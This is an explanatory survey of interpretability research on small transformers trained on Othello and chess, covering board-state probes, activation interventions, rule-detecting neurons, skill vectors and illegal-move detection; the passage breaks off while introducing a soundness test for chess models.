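# Small transformers trained on board games, modular arithmetic and formal languages as test subjects for interpretability

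## Othello: whether a move predictor represents the board

Small transformers trained on board games, modular arithmetic and formal languages are test subjects for interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. A transformer is the type of network behind large language models. Researchers train small ones from scratch on synthetic tasks, whose training data come from explicit rules, so they can compute the right answer exactly. They then try to work out each network's mechanism, the steps by which it turns its input into its output. Knowing the right answers does not reveal the mechanism, because a network may reach them in more than one way. One of the best-known tasks of this kind is predicting legal moves in Othello.

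Othello is a two-player game on an 8×8 board. It starts with two black and two white discs on the four centre squares, and Black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of the opponent's discs lies between the new disc and another of the player's own. Every disc in such a line then flips to the player's colour. A player without a legal move passes, and the game ends when neither side can move, after at most 60 placements. A filled square stays filled, but its disc can change colour many times, often because of a move several squares away.

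An Othello game is usually recorded as a list of the squares played. The list shows directly which squares hold discs, but working out their colours requires replaying all the flips. A short program can do this exactly, so the true board state is available after every move. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used these board states to test whether a network given only the list learns to represent the board in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing the list. Researchers call such an internal representation of the state behind the data a world model.

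### The network and its legal moves

Othello-GPT, the network they trained, is a GPT-style transformer. It reads a game as a sequence of tokens, one per move, from a vocabulary of 60, one for each playable square. Each position in the sequence starts with a vector of 512 numbers that stands for its token. Each of the 8 layers reads this vector, called the residual stream, and adds to it. In every layer, 8 attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and a feedforward part made of simple units called neurons then processes each position separately. The network has about 25 million parameters, the weights that training adjusts. The token vectors are initially random, so the input contains no information that C4 is next to B4. The network was trained to predict the next move in 20 million games in which both sides played random legal moves. Because the moves were random, there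 was no strategy to learn, and the best possible prediction spreads the probability over the legal moves and gives none to the rest.

On games outside the training set, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. A second network, which Li and colleagues trained on about 140,000 championship games, predicted an illegal move 5.17% of the time.

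Memorised games cannot explain the 0.01%. Black has four possible opening moves, and in a further run the authors removed every game that began with one of them, C5, which cuts away a quarter of the game tree. The resulting network still made only 0.02% errors on the test games. (Some boards from the missing quarter can arise by other move orders, but the network never sees boards, only moves.)

Checking only the top prediction is a lenient test, though. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) added up the probability that the same network gives to illegal moves. The total stays low for most of the game and climbs to 7.1% at move 58. Sampling moves from the network, instead of always taking the most probable one, would therefore occasionally produce an illegal move near the end.

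### Reading the board and changing it

Li and colleagues tested whether the network represents the board by training probes, small classifiers that take the residual stream at the latest move and label each square black, white or empty. Because a probe is trained on labelled boards, it might learn to compute part of the board itself from move information that any network passes along. They therefore trained the same probes on a network with random weights for comparison.

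A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums, did badly. Its lowest error was 20.4%, not far below its error of about 27% on the random network. A probe with one hidden layer reached 1.7% error at layer 7, but its error stayed above 25% on the random network. "Emergent World Representations" concluded that the network holds the board in an essentially nonlinear form. The nonlinear probe did worse on the championship network, where its lowest error was 9.4%.

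An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it. To test this, the researchers used an intervention, which means changing activations and checking whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. They took a position and chose one square to change, for example from white to black. They adjusted the activation at the last move by gradient descent until the probe's output matched the altered board, then ran the next layer and adjusted again, continuing to the final layer. The repetition matters because each layer also reads the unedited activations of earlier moves, which partly undoes the change.

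If the altered board has N legal moves, the model's top N predictions should be exactly those moves. Each wrongly included or omitted move counts as an error. Over 1,000 cases, the average was 0.12 errors, against 2.68 without the change to the activations. In another 1,000 cases, using boards that no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06, against 2.59. This second result is harder to explain away, because the model cannot have memorised continuations for such boards.

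Applying the same edit to each square in turn and recording how far the probability of a given move drops shows which squares the prediction depends on. For the network trained on random games, the squares with the largest effect were almost exactly those that made the move legal.

### Why the linear probe failed

The board representation had looked nonlinear because of how the discs were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) pointed out that one network predicts moves for both players, and that swapping all the colours along with the player to move leaves the legal squares unchanged. Legality therefore depends on whether each disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). When they trained linear probes on mine/yours/empty instead of black/white/empty, the probes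 recovered the board almost perfectly.

The square D5 shows why the choice of labels matters so much. Letters name rows and numbers name columns. At the start, D4 and E5 are black, and D5 and E4 are white. Black opens at D6, which traps D5 between D6 and D4 and turns it black. White can answer at C4, which flips D4 and leaves D5 black, or at C6, which flips D5 back to white. The variable $m$ is $+1$ if the disc on D5 is "mine" and $-1$ if it is "yours", and $p$ is $+1$ if Black is to move and $-1$ if White is.

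| Moves so far | To move | Colour of D5 | Relative label | $m$ | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D6 | White | black | yours | −1 | −1 |
| D6, C4 | Black | black | mine | +1 | +1 |
| D6, C6 | Black | white | yours | −1 | +1 |

The disc's relative label reverses after C4, even though the disc itself hasn't changed. C6 changes the disc's colour, but the relative label stays the same. The remaining combination, a white disc with White to move, gives $m = +1$ and $p = -1$.

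Suppose the residual stream stores $m$ along one direction and $p$ along another. The disc is black exactly when the product $mp$ is positive. A linear probe for "black" computes a score $am + bp + k$, which must be positive in both black cases and negative in both white ones. Adding the two black cases gives $2k > 0$ and adding the two white cases gives $2k < 0$, so no choice of weights works. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, which is why it succeeded, and its success does not require the network to store anything nonlinearly.

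The argument also explains the old linear probe's score. On average a little under half the squares are empty, and a linear probe can easily identify them. A probe that labelled every empty square correctly and guessed the colour of the rest at random would be right about 73% of the time. In tests by Nanda and colleagues, the black/white/empty probe scored about 75% at nearly every layer, while the mine/yours/empty probe scored 90.9% after the first layer and rose to 99.6%.

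The intervention also became simpler, adding one vector per layer instead of repeatedly running gradient descent. Each vector is the probe's direction for the desired label, scaled by a constant. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors per case, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.72 for no edit.

They found a further direction that marks the discs flipped by the latest move. Subtracting it cut the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, a real but less clean effect. In the second half of the game, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board. The network may therefore have another way to find legal moves besides using the board, even though editing the board still works late in the game. The next section covers how the network gets from moves to board and from board to legal moves.

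Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own 8-layer network and got nearly the same figures, about 75% at every layer with the old labels and 90.8% rising to 99.5% with the new ones.

### How much a probe score is worth

These scores need baselines for comparison. Guessing "empty" for every square scores about 46%, and a random network scores higher. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes a baseline that isolates the hard part of the task, which neither of these does.

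The idea is to declare in advance a set of simple inputs and to train ordinary classifiers on them without any access to the network. Their best accuracy is the floor. The ceiling is what the full input allows, which in Othello is exactly 1, because the moves fix the board. The gap between the two is the headroom, and a probe with accuracy $a$ recovers the share

$$U = \frac{a - f}{1 - f}$$

of it, where $f$ is the floor. A negative value means that the probe does worse than the simple inputs alone.

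Garg built the baseline for Othello in three steps. A classifier given only the move number and the square's position correctly labels 62% of squares as black, white or empty. Adding whether the square was among the last four moves, which player moved there, and how far it lies from the latest move raises this to 66%. The third version also includes whether anyone has played on the square, who did, and how long ago. This describes the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped, and it reaches 80%, so any improvement beyond that comes from accounting for flips.

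| Labels | Probe | Probe accuracy | Floor without flips | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black/white/empty | linear | 0.74 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| black/white/empty | nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| mine/yours/empty | linear | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The old linear probe scored 74%, below the floor set by a classifier that knows only who played where, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks the board. The original argument rested on the nonlinear probe, but the floor weakens that result too. A classifier that never simulates a flip can get most of the way from guessing to a near-perfect score. Comparison with a random network did not show this, since probes on that network stayed around 75%.

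The 45% for the nonlinear probe is probably too low. Garg trained each square's probe on about 4,700 positions, far fewer than the original work used, and therefore treats the resulting shares as lower bounds. Putting the 1.7% error of Li and colleagues into the formula with the same floor gives a share of about 91%, close to the linear mine/yours figure. The comparison is rough because the two experiments sampled positions differently, but it suggests that Garg's nonlinear probe had too little training data.

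The shares may also err in the other direction, because a baseline that approximated flips with a few rules of thumb would score above 0.80 and lower every share. Nobody has yet shown how high such a baseline could score.

The most important claim still holds. With mine/yours labels, a weighted sum of activations correctly identifies the great majority of squares that the placement record gets wrong. The intervention results also stand, because the floor concerns only what can be read from the activations, not how the network uses them.

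Probing for the board and editing it can give different results. Hazineh and colleagues trained small networks, some with only one layer and one attention head. Even the smallest picks a legal move about 95% of the time. A linear probe reads the board from a one-layer network with roughly 91% accuracy, about as well as from the first layer of an 8-layer network and comfortably above a floor of 81%. When they edited the represented board, the predictions changed to match in a network with four layers and one head per layer, but not in one-layer networks.

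In the 8-layer version, edits confined to one layer worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits at the last two layers did nothing, although the probe is close to its most accurate there. By that point, the choice of move no longer seems to depend on the board information in those layers.

Cao and colleagues found that linear probes on layer 5 separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish three classes of illegal move: moves onto occupied squares, moves that trap no opposing discs, and moves that would have been legal for the other player. They also tried a detector that needs no labels, based on how far the activation shifts from one move to the next. It scores a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. They report this as a correlation and did not test whether editing the activations along these lines would make the network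 predict illegal moves.

### Other architectures

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven language models: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, all seven had next-move error rates below 0.1%, with or without pretraining on ordinary text, so the skill does not depend on one architecture. Error rates were between about 3% and 6% when the models had to predict two moves in a row.

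It does depend on a great deal of data. With 20,000 random games the models without prior language training still erred on 24% to 38% of moves, and with 2 million on 8% to 16%. Prior training on text tended to hurt at the smaller sizes. Championship games are easier in this respect. Around 130,000 of them brought the error of the same models down to between 3.6% and 5.7%, while 200,000 random games left it between 14% and 21%. Expert play covers far less of the game tree, so a low error rate on it demands less. (The trouble that championship training causes comes up in the section on taxi routes, Othello and orbits.)

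The paper's main test fits a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's on the same games, then measures how similar the two sets are. It does not read the board square by square. The similarities are high, mostly between 0.7 and 0.97, but two models that both encoded the recent moves and the stage of the game would also have similar activations after the mapping, whether or not they represented the board. The paper's claim to offer considerably stronger evidence for a board representation than the earlier probes is therefore hard to accept.

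The choice of models makes this worse, because for the alignment test Yuan and Søgaard used versions trained on only 20,000 games, which still made illegal moves about a quarter of the time or more. A shared, accurate representation of the board cannot explain high similarity between networks that have not yet mastered the rules. The paper replicates the behavioural result well but is a weak replication of the finding about representation.

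### Two rule sets in one network

A sharper test is to change the rules. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks of the original size on mixtures of two games, 20 million sequences from each, and compared the board directions that linear probes found for each game. They used ordinary Othello and three variants:

- NoMidFlip keeps the rules for legal moves but flips only the outermost two discs in a trapped line.
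- DelFlank starts from a different layout, allows a move next to any disc of one's own, and deletes trapped discs instead of flipping them.
- Iago is ordinary Othello with the tokens scrambled, so that each square goes by an arbitrary new name.

All the networks predicted close to optimally, and mine/yours/empty probes worked for every game. For Othello and NoMidFlip, the probe directions were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the early and late layers. This is not very surprising, since the two games produce identical boards until a player traps three or more discs in a line.

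For DelFlank, the more informative case, the similarity was about 0.67 and rose above 0.90 at most layers after the best-fitting rotation. Some of that rise comes from the fitting itself, which brings even random directions to about 0.68.

They then ran the usual intervention, but edited the board of one game with probe directions learned from the other. The errors were nearly as low as with the matching probe, even for DelFlank. A direction with a cosine of 0.67 still points mostly the right way, and they intervened at all eight layers at once, with a strength they describe as not fully optimised. So the result shows that the two games share enough of a representation for edits to carry over, but not that the representations are the same.

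The network's directions for Othello and NoMidFlip are nearly the same, but they diverge more for squares where the two games conflict more often. For each square, Chawla and colleagues computed how often the games disagree about its contents after the same moves. By layer 8, this frequency explained 95% of the variation in how far the directions diverged.

The network's choice between the two games depends on a few components around layers 4 and 5. After an opening that is legal in both, ordinary Othello gets 48% of the probability the network puts on moves that only one game allows. Pushing these components toward Othello raised this share to 68%, and pushing them toward NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%. The same push on a neighbouring attention head had no effect.

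With DelFlank, on sequences that are legal in both games, a layer-5 probe recovers the Othello board with 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%, though both boards follow from the moves. Such sequences almost vanish from the DelFlank training data after about move 12, so training hardly ever rewarded keeping both boards, whereas with NoMidFlip it did. The network therefore represents the board that helps it predict moves, which need not be every board consistent with the input.

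The clearest result comes from Iago, the scrambled game. Its directions and Othello's have a similarity of 0.03, no better than chance, so they are nearly orthogonal. After a rotation the similarity rises to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions.

A rotation fitted to 192 probe directions might match them by chance, so the researchers also estimated one 512×512 rotation from the activations, pooled across all layers. They fed the network an ordinary Othello game, applied the rotation at a single layer, and let the remaining layers run. The network then predicted the legal moves under the scrambled names almost perfectly. This worked at every layer except the eighth. Without the rotation, the predictions were far worse than uniform guessing.

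The form of the network's representation of the board therefore does not depend on what the squares are called. The network learned the same arrangement twice, in different orientations, rather than merging the two vocabularies into a single board. The experiments cover only equal mixtures of two games and one network size, so they do not show how a network would handle many rule sets or a rare one.

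### Structure among the directions

A linear probe for the board consists of 192 directions, three for each of 64 squares, and treats them as unrelated. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for the relations. Their probe learns one vector $r_s$ for each square, one vector $f_c$ for each label (mine, yours or empty), and a linear map that turns the activation into a matrix $B$. The score for label $c$ on square $s$ is

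$$r_s^\top B f_c .$$

The probe has one vector for each of the 64 squares and one for each of the three labels, instead of a separate direction for every combination of square and label. With 52 numbers per square and 2 per label, it reaches 99% accuracy using 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the separate directions. One label dimension separates empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separates mine from yours. Interventions through this probe bring the errors close to zero, as they do with the plain linear probe. Multiplying out its parameters gives nearly the same directions that a plain probe learns.

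The compression is smaller than the parameter counts suggest. The three labels for each square need only two independent scores, so a full description of the board takes at most 128 numbers, and the matrix $B$ still has 104.

To check that the new probe's smaller parameter count reflected more than ordinary redundancy, Lee and colleagues used a standard low-rank approximation to cut the plain probe to a similar size. The reduced probe got 85%. This comparison somewhat favors the new probe, because it was trained under its constraint, whereas the plain probe was cut down only after training.

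The geometry of the square vectors is better evidence. Around 60% of the vectors nearest to each square's vector belong to its neighbours on the board. The row and column distance between two squares explains 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors are. This figure fell to 24% when random codes for the same boards replaced the network's activations, and it was 3% with randomly coloured boards, so part of the pattern comes from the boards themselves. The rest seems to come from the network, which was given no information about which squares are adjacent.

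None of this shows that Othello-GPT computes with separate square and colour vectors. The paper explicitly disclaims that conclusion and leaves the link between these factors and the network's mechanism to future work.

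## Othello: how the network works out the board and the legal moves

Probes and edits show that Othello-GPT represents the board and that its predictions depend on that representation. They don't show how the network works out the board from a list of moves, or the legal moves from the board. A person would replay the game, updating the board after every move, but Othello-GPT has too few layers to do that.

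### Why the network cannot replay the game

Each token position passes through eight layers, usually numbered 0 to 7. At each layer, it can read only what earlier positions had computed by the previous layer. If the finished board after move 20 appears at layer 5, the position for move 21 can first read it at layer 6, and the position for move 22 can read that result at layer 7, which leaves no layer for move 23. Replaying a whole game this way takes about one layer per move, so Nanda and colleagues put the requirement at 60 layers.

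*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives the general form of this limit, which is that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot track a changing state over arbitrarily long sequences, assuming the problem classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. Roughly, TC⁰ contains problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, and NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proves that tracking a chessboard is as hard as any problem in NC¹, because chess moves from a specially built position can encode any sequence of rearrangements of five objects.

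These theorems concern games of unlimited length. An Othello game has at most 60 placements, so the theorems do not rule out an exact eight-layer solution, but such a solution would have to do much of the computation in parallel.

*Chess-World-Model* (Walker, 2026) provides some experimental support for the limit. Walker trained networks on 10 million human chess games to output the exact board after a list of moves. Recurrent networks, which carry a state forward from each move to the next, did far better than a transformer at about 3 and 8 million parameters. Scores on human games largely levelled off by 18 million parameters, but the architectures' scores on random games of matching length still differed at 43 million. The architectures differ in other ways too, so depth may not be the only cause.

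The one-layer networks of Hazineh and colleagues cannot replay even two moves, but they still pick a legal move about 95% of the time.

### Finding the empty squares

A square is filled exactly when its token has appeared, so the network can tell which squares are empty without replaying the game. Othello-GPT does this almost entirely in layer 0. Nanda and colleagues found that a probe could tell empty from filled squares with 76.8% accuracy before the first attention step and 98.9% right after it.

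The working note *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* reports that layer 0 has one neuron for each of the 60 playable squares. Each neuron is active exactly when its square is the latest move, and its output marks that square as filled. For earlier moves, one attention head copies the previous move's square to the current position in the sequence, and another does the same for the move before that. Other heads in the layer attend to all the earlier moves of one player, which would cover the rest of the game, but the note does not check that part.

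### One rule for three squares

Colours are harder to work out because they depend on every earlier flip. A second note from the same project, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, examines one neuron that helps with this, L1N421 (number 421 in layer 1). The neuron concerns column 4, where A4 is on the edge and B4, C4 and D4 lie directly below it.

When a player moves at A4, the discs below it often flip to that player's colour. The network is now predicting the other player's move, so those discs count as "theirs". Neuron L1N421 approximates this update. If A4 is the latest move and B4 and C4 are both filled, it shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

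1. The token for A4 activates the layer-0 neuron that detects this move, which pushes L1N421 to fire.
2. Three attention heads in layer 0 carry forward whether B4 appeared earlier in the game.
3. If B4 did not appear, another layer-0 neuron, L0N377, fires and blocks L1N421.
4. If nothing blocks L1N421, it adds a vector to the residual stream that moves all three squares towards "theirs".

The note does not explain how an empty C4 blocks the neuron.

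In the game where the analysis began, the network's internal label for C4 changed from undecided after layer 0 to "theirs" after layer 1. Neuron L1N421 supplied about 37% of that change, and A4 accounted for about 60% of the neuron's activation, so the path from A4 through L1N421 explains a little over a fifth of the shift. Two other neurons that also push squares below A4 towards "theirs" supplied another 30% of the layer's direct contribution, so several overlapping rules contribute to the same label.

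The rule checks whether B4 and C4 are filled but ignores their colours, so it should sometimes be wrong. In 13 of 50 test games, a move at A4 left at least one of the two squares empty or "mine". The neuron did not fire in the six games with an empty square, but it fired wrongly in the other seven. In those seven games, the network left the affected squares undecided or labelled them "theirs" in the early layers, then reached the correct label somewhere between layers 1 and 4.

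This is good evidence for one rule. The note's larger claim, that the network builds the whole board from a large number of similar rules, is a conjecture based on that one case.

### From the board to the legal moves

The case study of L1N421 covers how the network works out the board, but not how it then finds the legal moves. For example, if B4 has just become "theirs", B3 is empty and B5 is "mine", a move at B3 traps B4 and is therefore legal. A neuron that detects this combination could raise the probability of B3 directly.

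The project that produced the two notes looked for neurons of this kind. Counting every direction and every possible number of trapped discs, each playable square has between 15 and 18 patterns that make a move there legal. The researchers found 610 neurons that almost perfectly detect one or more patterns for a single move. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 cover 75% of all the patterns, and a looser standard raises this to 91%. (Their total of 1,036 patterns includes 76 for the four centre squares, where no one can ever play, so coverage of the useful patterns may be higher.)

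Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a sequence of yes/no questions, to predict its activation from the true board, the latest move and the discs it flipped. Each path through the tree that ends in high activation gives a rule, such as "this square is empty, the next is theirs, and the one after that is mine". The neuron is described by a list of these rules, any one of which is enough to activate it.

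In layer 5, the decision trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons, or 45%. Layers 5 and 6, which mostly turn the board into legal moves, had the most neurons that the trees explained this well. The trees apply at most four tests to a position, enough to describe a line with two trapped discs but not three, so some of the neurons they failed to describe may follow longer rules.

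When Singh and colleagues replaced the well-described neurons with the outputs of their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the neurons or fixing them at their average values sharply reduced accuracy, especially in layers 5 and 6. The trees therefore capture most of what these neurons contribute.

The researchers also ran a finer test of whether the neurons do the particular job in their descriptions. For each playable square, they chose two three-square patterns that make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They ablated (removed) the neurons whose rules matched one pattern, then compared the effect on positions containing only that pattern with the effect on positions containing only the other. The figures below leave out the 12 squares around the centre, where the effects were less specific.

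| Effect of the ablation on the legal move | Matching pattern | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 10% of its original probability | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |
| Falls below 1% of its original probability | 7.7% of cases | 0.76% |

According to the paper's abstract, the damage is five to ten times greater for the matching pattern. That holds for the stricter cutoffs, but the average fall is only twice as large. In about two-thirds of cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability after the ablation. Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing other mechanisms. Some of these cases may have a simpler cause, because a third line can make the same move legal and the filter they describe does not exclude such positions.

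The network is unlikely to hold a spare copy of the board. Removing the board directions from the layer-5 activations and training a new linear probe reduced probe accuracy from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance for three labels.

Late in the game, the legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the board, so the network may not need the whole board to find them. Nanda and colleagues found the same order even when they required the board to be right only on the squares that decide legality. An empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move as the board fills up, so a crude rule about the squares around it may often be enough.

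### Evidence for a more general flip mechanism

The decision trees explain much less about how the network computes the board, because the neurons they describe well are concentrated in later layers. Some support for local rules at that earlier stage comes from a different network. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer model with 1.2 million parameters and split each layer's output into simpler features with a method based on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Already in the first layer, some features respond to a move at one particular square that flips the disc above it or to its right. Local features therefore also occur in a much smaller network than the 25-million-parameter one. But a feature's description doesn't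 show how the network determines that the disc flips.

Jim Maar's 2025 write-up of his bachelor's thesis, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, compares neurons with rules for exact flips. Such a rule holds when a given number of "mine" discs must flip along a given direction before the line reaches a "yours" disc on a given square. Maar compares a neuron's average activation when a rule holds with its average when it doesn't. The network's activation function never goes below about −0.17, so he takes a difference of that size as a sign that the neuron is active when the rule holds and inactive otherwise.

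Maar's work also points to a different mechanism. Singh and colleagues describe it as global circuits that carry changes of ownership across moves, which their trees cannot capture. The idea makes sense in Othello because a disc belongs to the player who last placed or flipped it. If the network marks the discs that each move flips, attention can collect the marks from many earlier moves at once. Nanda and colleagues could read these marks with moderate accuracy after layer 0 and very well by layer 3. In Hazineh and colleagues' network, almost every attention head in the third and fourth layers attends to just one player's moves, as such a mechanism would require.

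The two accounts are compatible. Whether a move flips a disc depends on the colours along the line, which the early layers have not fully worked out. Local rules could supply first guesses about the flips, and attention could combine and correct them. These experiments do not measure how much each contributes to the final board.

### Illegal moves and their traces

A network that combines imperfect rules should occasionally fail to correct a wrong one. When Cao and colleagues generated 1,000 games by sampling from Othello-GPT's predictions, 885 contained only legal moves. The illegal moves in the other 115 fit the local-rule account but don't confirm it, since any network of this kind gives illegal moves at least a tiny probability. A better test would check whether the errors occur in positions where known rules misfire. The project behind the two notes left this for future work.

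Cao and colleagues instead tested whether an illegal move can be detected from the activations. They replaced one move in each legal game with an illegal one. A linear probe at the altered move gave a random illegal move a higher score than a random legal one 94% of the time (an AUROC of 0.94). A second probe, which also classified illegal moves by the rule they broke, was right 78% of the time and did worst on moves to occupied squares.

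Their detector without labels measures how far the layer-5 activation $z_t$ moves at each step,

$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert ,$$

and compares this distance with the usual one at the same point in legal games. The score is high when the steps become unusually short, judged by comparing four steps starting at the suspect move with the four before it. One possible reason is that a move that traps nothing triggers fewer changes to the represented board. The detector's AUROC of about 0.68 hides a difference that fits this idea: it reaches 0.76 for moves to empty squares that trap no discs but only 0.60 for moves to occupied squares.

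Measuring the steps in sparse autoencoder features instead of raw activations raised the overall AUROC to about 0.75 for the best of eight types. Choosing the best of eight on the same games probably inflates that figure slightly. The detector also needs the three moves after the suspect one, so it cannot flag a violation as it happens. On raw activations, 37% of legal moves scored above Cao and colleagues' threshold. The linear probe is much more accurate, but it needs labelled examples of illegal moves.

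### Whether local rules make a poor world model

A move is legal exactly when at least one of its 15 to 18 patterns is present, so a network that checked for all of them would apply the rule of the game without error. It would do so with many separate detectors instead of one procedure reused for every square. Calling this way of computing legal moves from the board a "heuristic" is misleading, because the word suggests a shortcut used in place of a proper algorithm.

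Fast parallel circuits often consist of many local checks. A circuit can add two binary numbers in a fixed number of steps by checking, for every digit at once, whether a carry starts to the right and passes through all the digits in between. No single part of the circuit looks like addition. A program that loops over the squares of an Othello board would also become a large collection of local checks if a machine ran every iteration at once.

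The word fits the board computation better, since L1N421's rule is sometimes false. But such rules are useful because the network's depth is limited. Layer 1 already has information about which squares are filled, but the colours are still partly undetermined, so "filled" is a useful substitute for "held by the opponent". Later layers can then correct the mistakes. This may be close to the best that eight layers can do, although no one has proved it or built a better set of weights by hand.

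The rules can also produce an accurate board, as the near-perfect probe scores show. It remains unclear how systematic they are. Neuron L1N421 applies only to column 4 below A4. If the other columns and edges have matching neurons, a short description could generate all the rules, which would amount to an algorithm written out in parallel. If the network has such rules only where they were often useful in the training games, its board should be less reliable in rare positions.

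## Chess: board state, player skill and illegal moves

Chess is a harder task for a network than Othello. A square is empty or holds one of six types of piece in one of two colours, so it has 13 possible states, compared with three in Othello. Pieces also leave their squares, so a square named in the move list may later be empty again. Which moves are legal can depend on earlier moves as well as the current arrangement of the pieces. For example, a player may castle (move the king and a rook in one turn) only if neither piece has moved before.

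The data also differ because players in human games choose their moves to win. A program can still compute the exact board after any list of moves, but no explicit rule generates the moves, so chess is only partly a synthetic task. A network that predicts human moves gains little accuracy by distinguishing an illegal move from a terrible legal one, because people rarely play either. The weaker results of the Othello network trained on championship games had left open whether a network could learn to track the board accurately from human games.

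### Learning the board from human games

In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained a 12-layer transformer on 200,000 games. Their notation gives each move as two squares, so "f1b5" moves the piece on f1 to b5. The network can therefore be tested without a probe, by giving it the moves so far and a starting square and seeing which destination it predicts. After 51 to 100 moves, the destination was legal 97.7% of the time when the starting square held the piece that the human player moved next, and 91.9% of the time when it held another piece that could have moved.

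Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the Othello championship network had been trained on too few games. Karvonen trained two networks on 16 million chess games from the website Lichess, about 120 times as many games as the Othello network had. One had 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other had 16 layers and 50 million parameters. Both processed ordinary chess notation one character at a time ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3"), so they also had to learn how characters combine to form a move.

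The smaller network made legal moves 99.6% of the time and the larger one 99.8%. Against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish, they scored 46% and 64%, with a draw counting as half a win. All 100 games in a random sample had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the networks were not replaying memorised games.

Linear probes chose one of the 13 labels for each square, with separate probes for White's and Black's moves to avoid the colour problem from Othello. The best probes labelled 99.1% of squares correctly in the smaller network and 99.6% in the larger, compared with about 75% in networks with random weights. At least half of a chessboard is always empty, which inflates these percentages. But the F1 score, which penalises both missed pieces and false detections, was also high, at 0.97 or more for each type of piece, compared with 0.47 to 0.68 in the random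 networks.

Karvonen tested whether the predictions depend on this board by deleting pieces from it. In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen chose a piece that the network was about to move, such as a pawn on C2, subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on C2" from the residual stream, and left the list of moves unchanged. Karvonen then sampled five new moves.

| Network | Activations | Legal on the real board | Legal with the piece removed |
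|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | unedited | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers | edited | 81.8% | 90.4% |
| 16 layers | unedited | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers | edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |

The rise from 41% to 90% might have occurred only because the edit made the network less likely to move that pawn. This would remove most of the illegal moves without changing anything else about the board.

The column for the real board helps to rule this out. Some moves, such as a queen landing on C2, are legal only once the pawn is gone. Such moves must make up at least 8.6% of the smaller network's moves after the edit (90.4 minus 81.8), and the unedited network almost never plays them. So at least some of the time the edit makes the network move as if the square were empty. The edit also blurs the represented positions of other pawns, which may be one reason a tenth of the moves are still illegal.

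### Player skill

Strong and weak players choose different moves, so a network can predict a game better by estimating the players' skill. Karvonen trained linear probes to distinguish weaker players (Elo ratings below 1550) from stronger ones (above 2050). The probes were right 88.6% of the time on the smaller network and 90.5% on the larger, compared with about 70% on random networks. Skill probes were most accurate at the last layer, while board-state probes were most accurate at an earlier one.

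The random networks are a weak baseline, because a classifier given a few simple features, such as how many pieces each side has lost, might also beat 70%. Karvonen did not test such a classifier.

The interventions are better evidence. Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players, and added the resulting vector to the network's activations while it played Stockfish. Some games began from the normal position and others after 20 random moves.

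| Start | Network | Score, unedited | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 8 layers | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| normal | 16 layers | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 20 random moves | 8 layers | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |
| 20 random moves | 16 layers | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The worse play in the last column is weak evidence because many kinds of damage could cause it, although more than 98% of the moves stayed legal. The gain after random openings is much harder to explain as damage. Karvonen's explanation is that random moves resemble weak players' moves, so the network predicts more weak moves. The skill probe's results support this, since it classified 99.4% of games with random openings as low-skill. Bad play in a strange position therefore doesn't mean that the network has lost track of the board.

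### Forcing an illegal reply

A legal-move rate of 99.8% is an average over ordinary games. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, instead tested for soundness, which allows no exceptions. Let $W(s)$ be the set of legal continuations of a move sequence $s$, and let $m(s)$ be the move that the network outputs. The network is sound if

$$m(s) \in W(s) \quad \text{for every valid } s \text{ with } W(s) \neq \emptyset .$$

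A sound network may ignore many legal moves, as long as it never outputs an illegal one.

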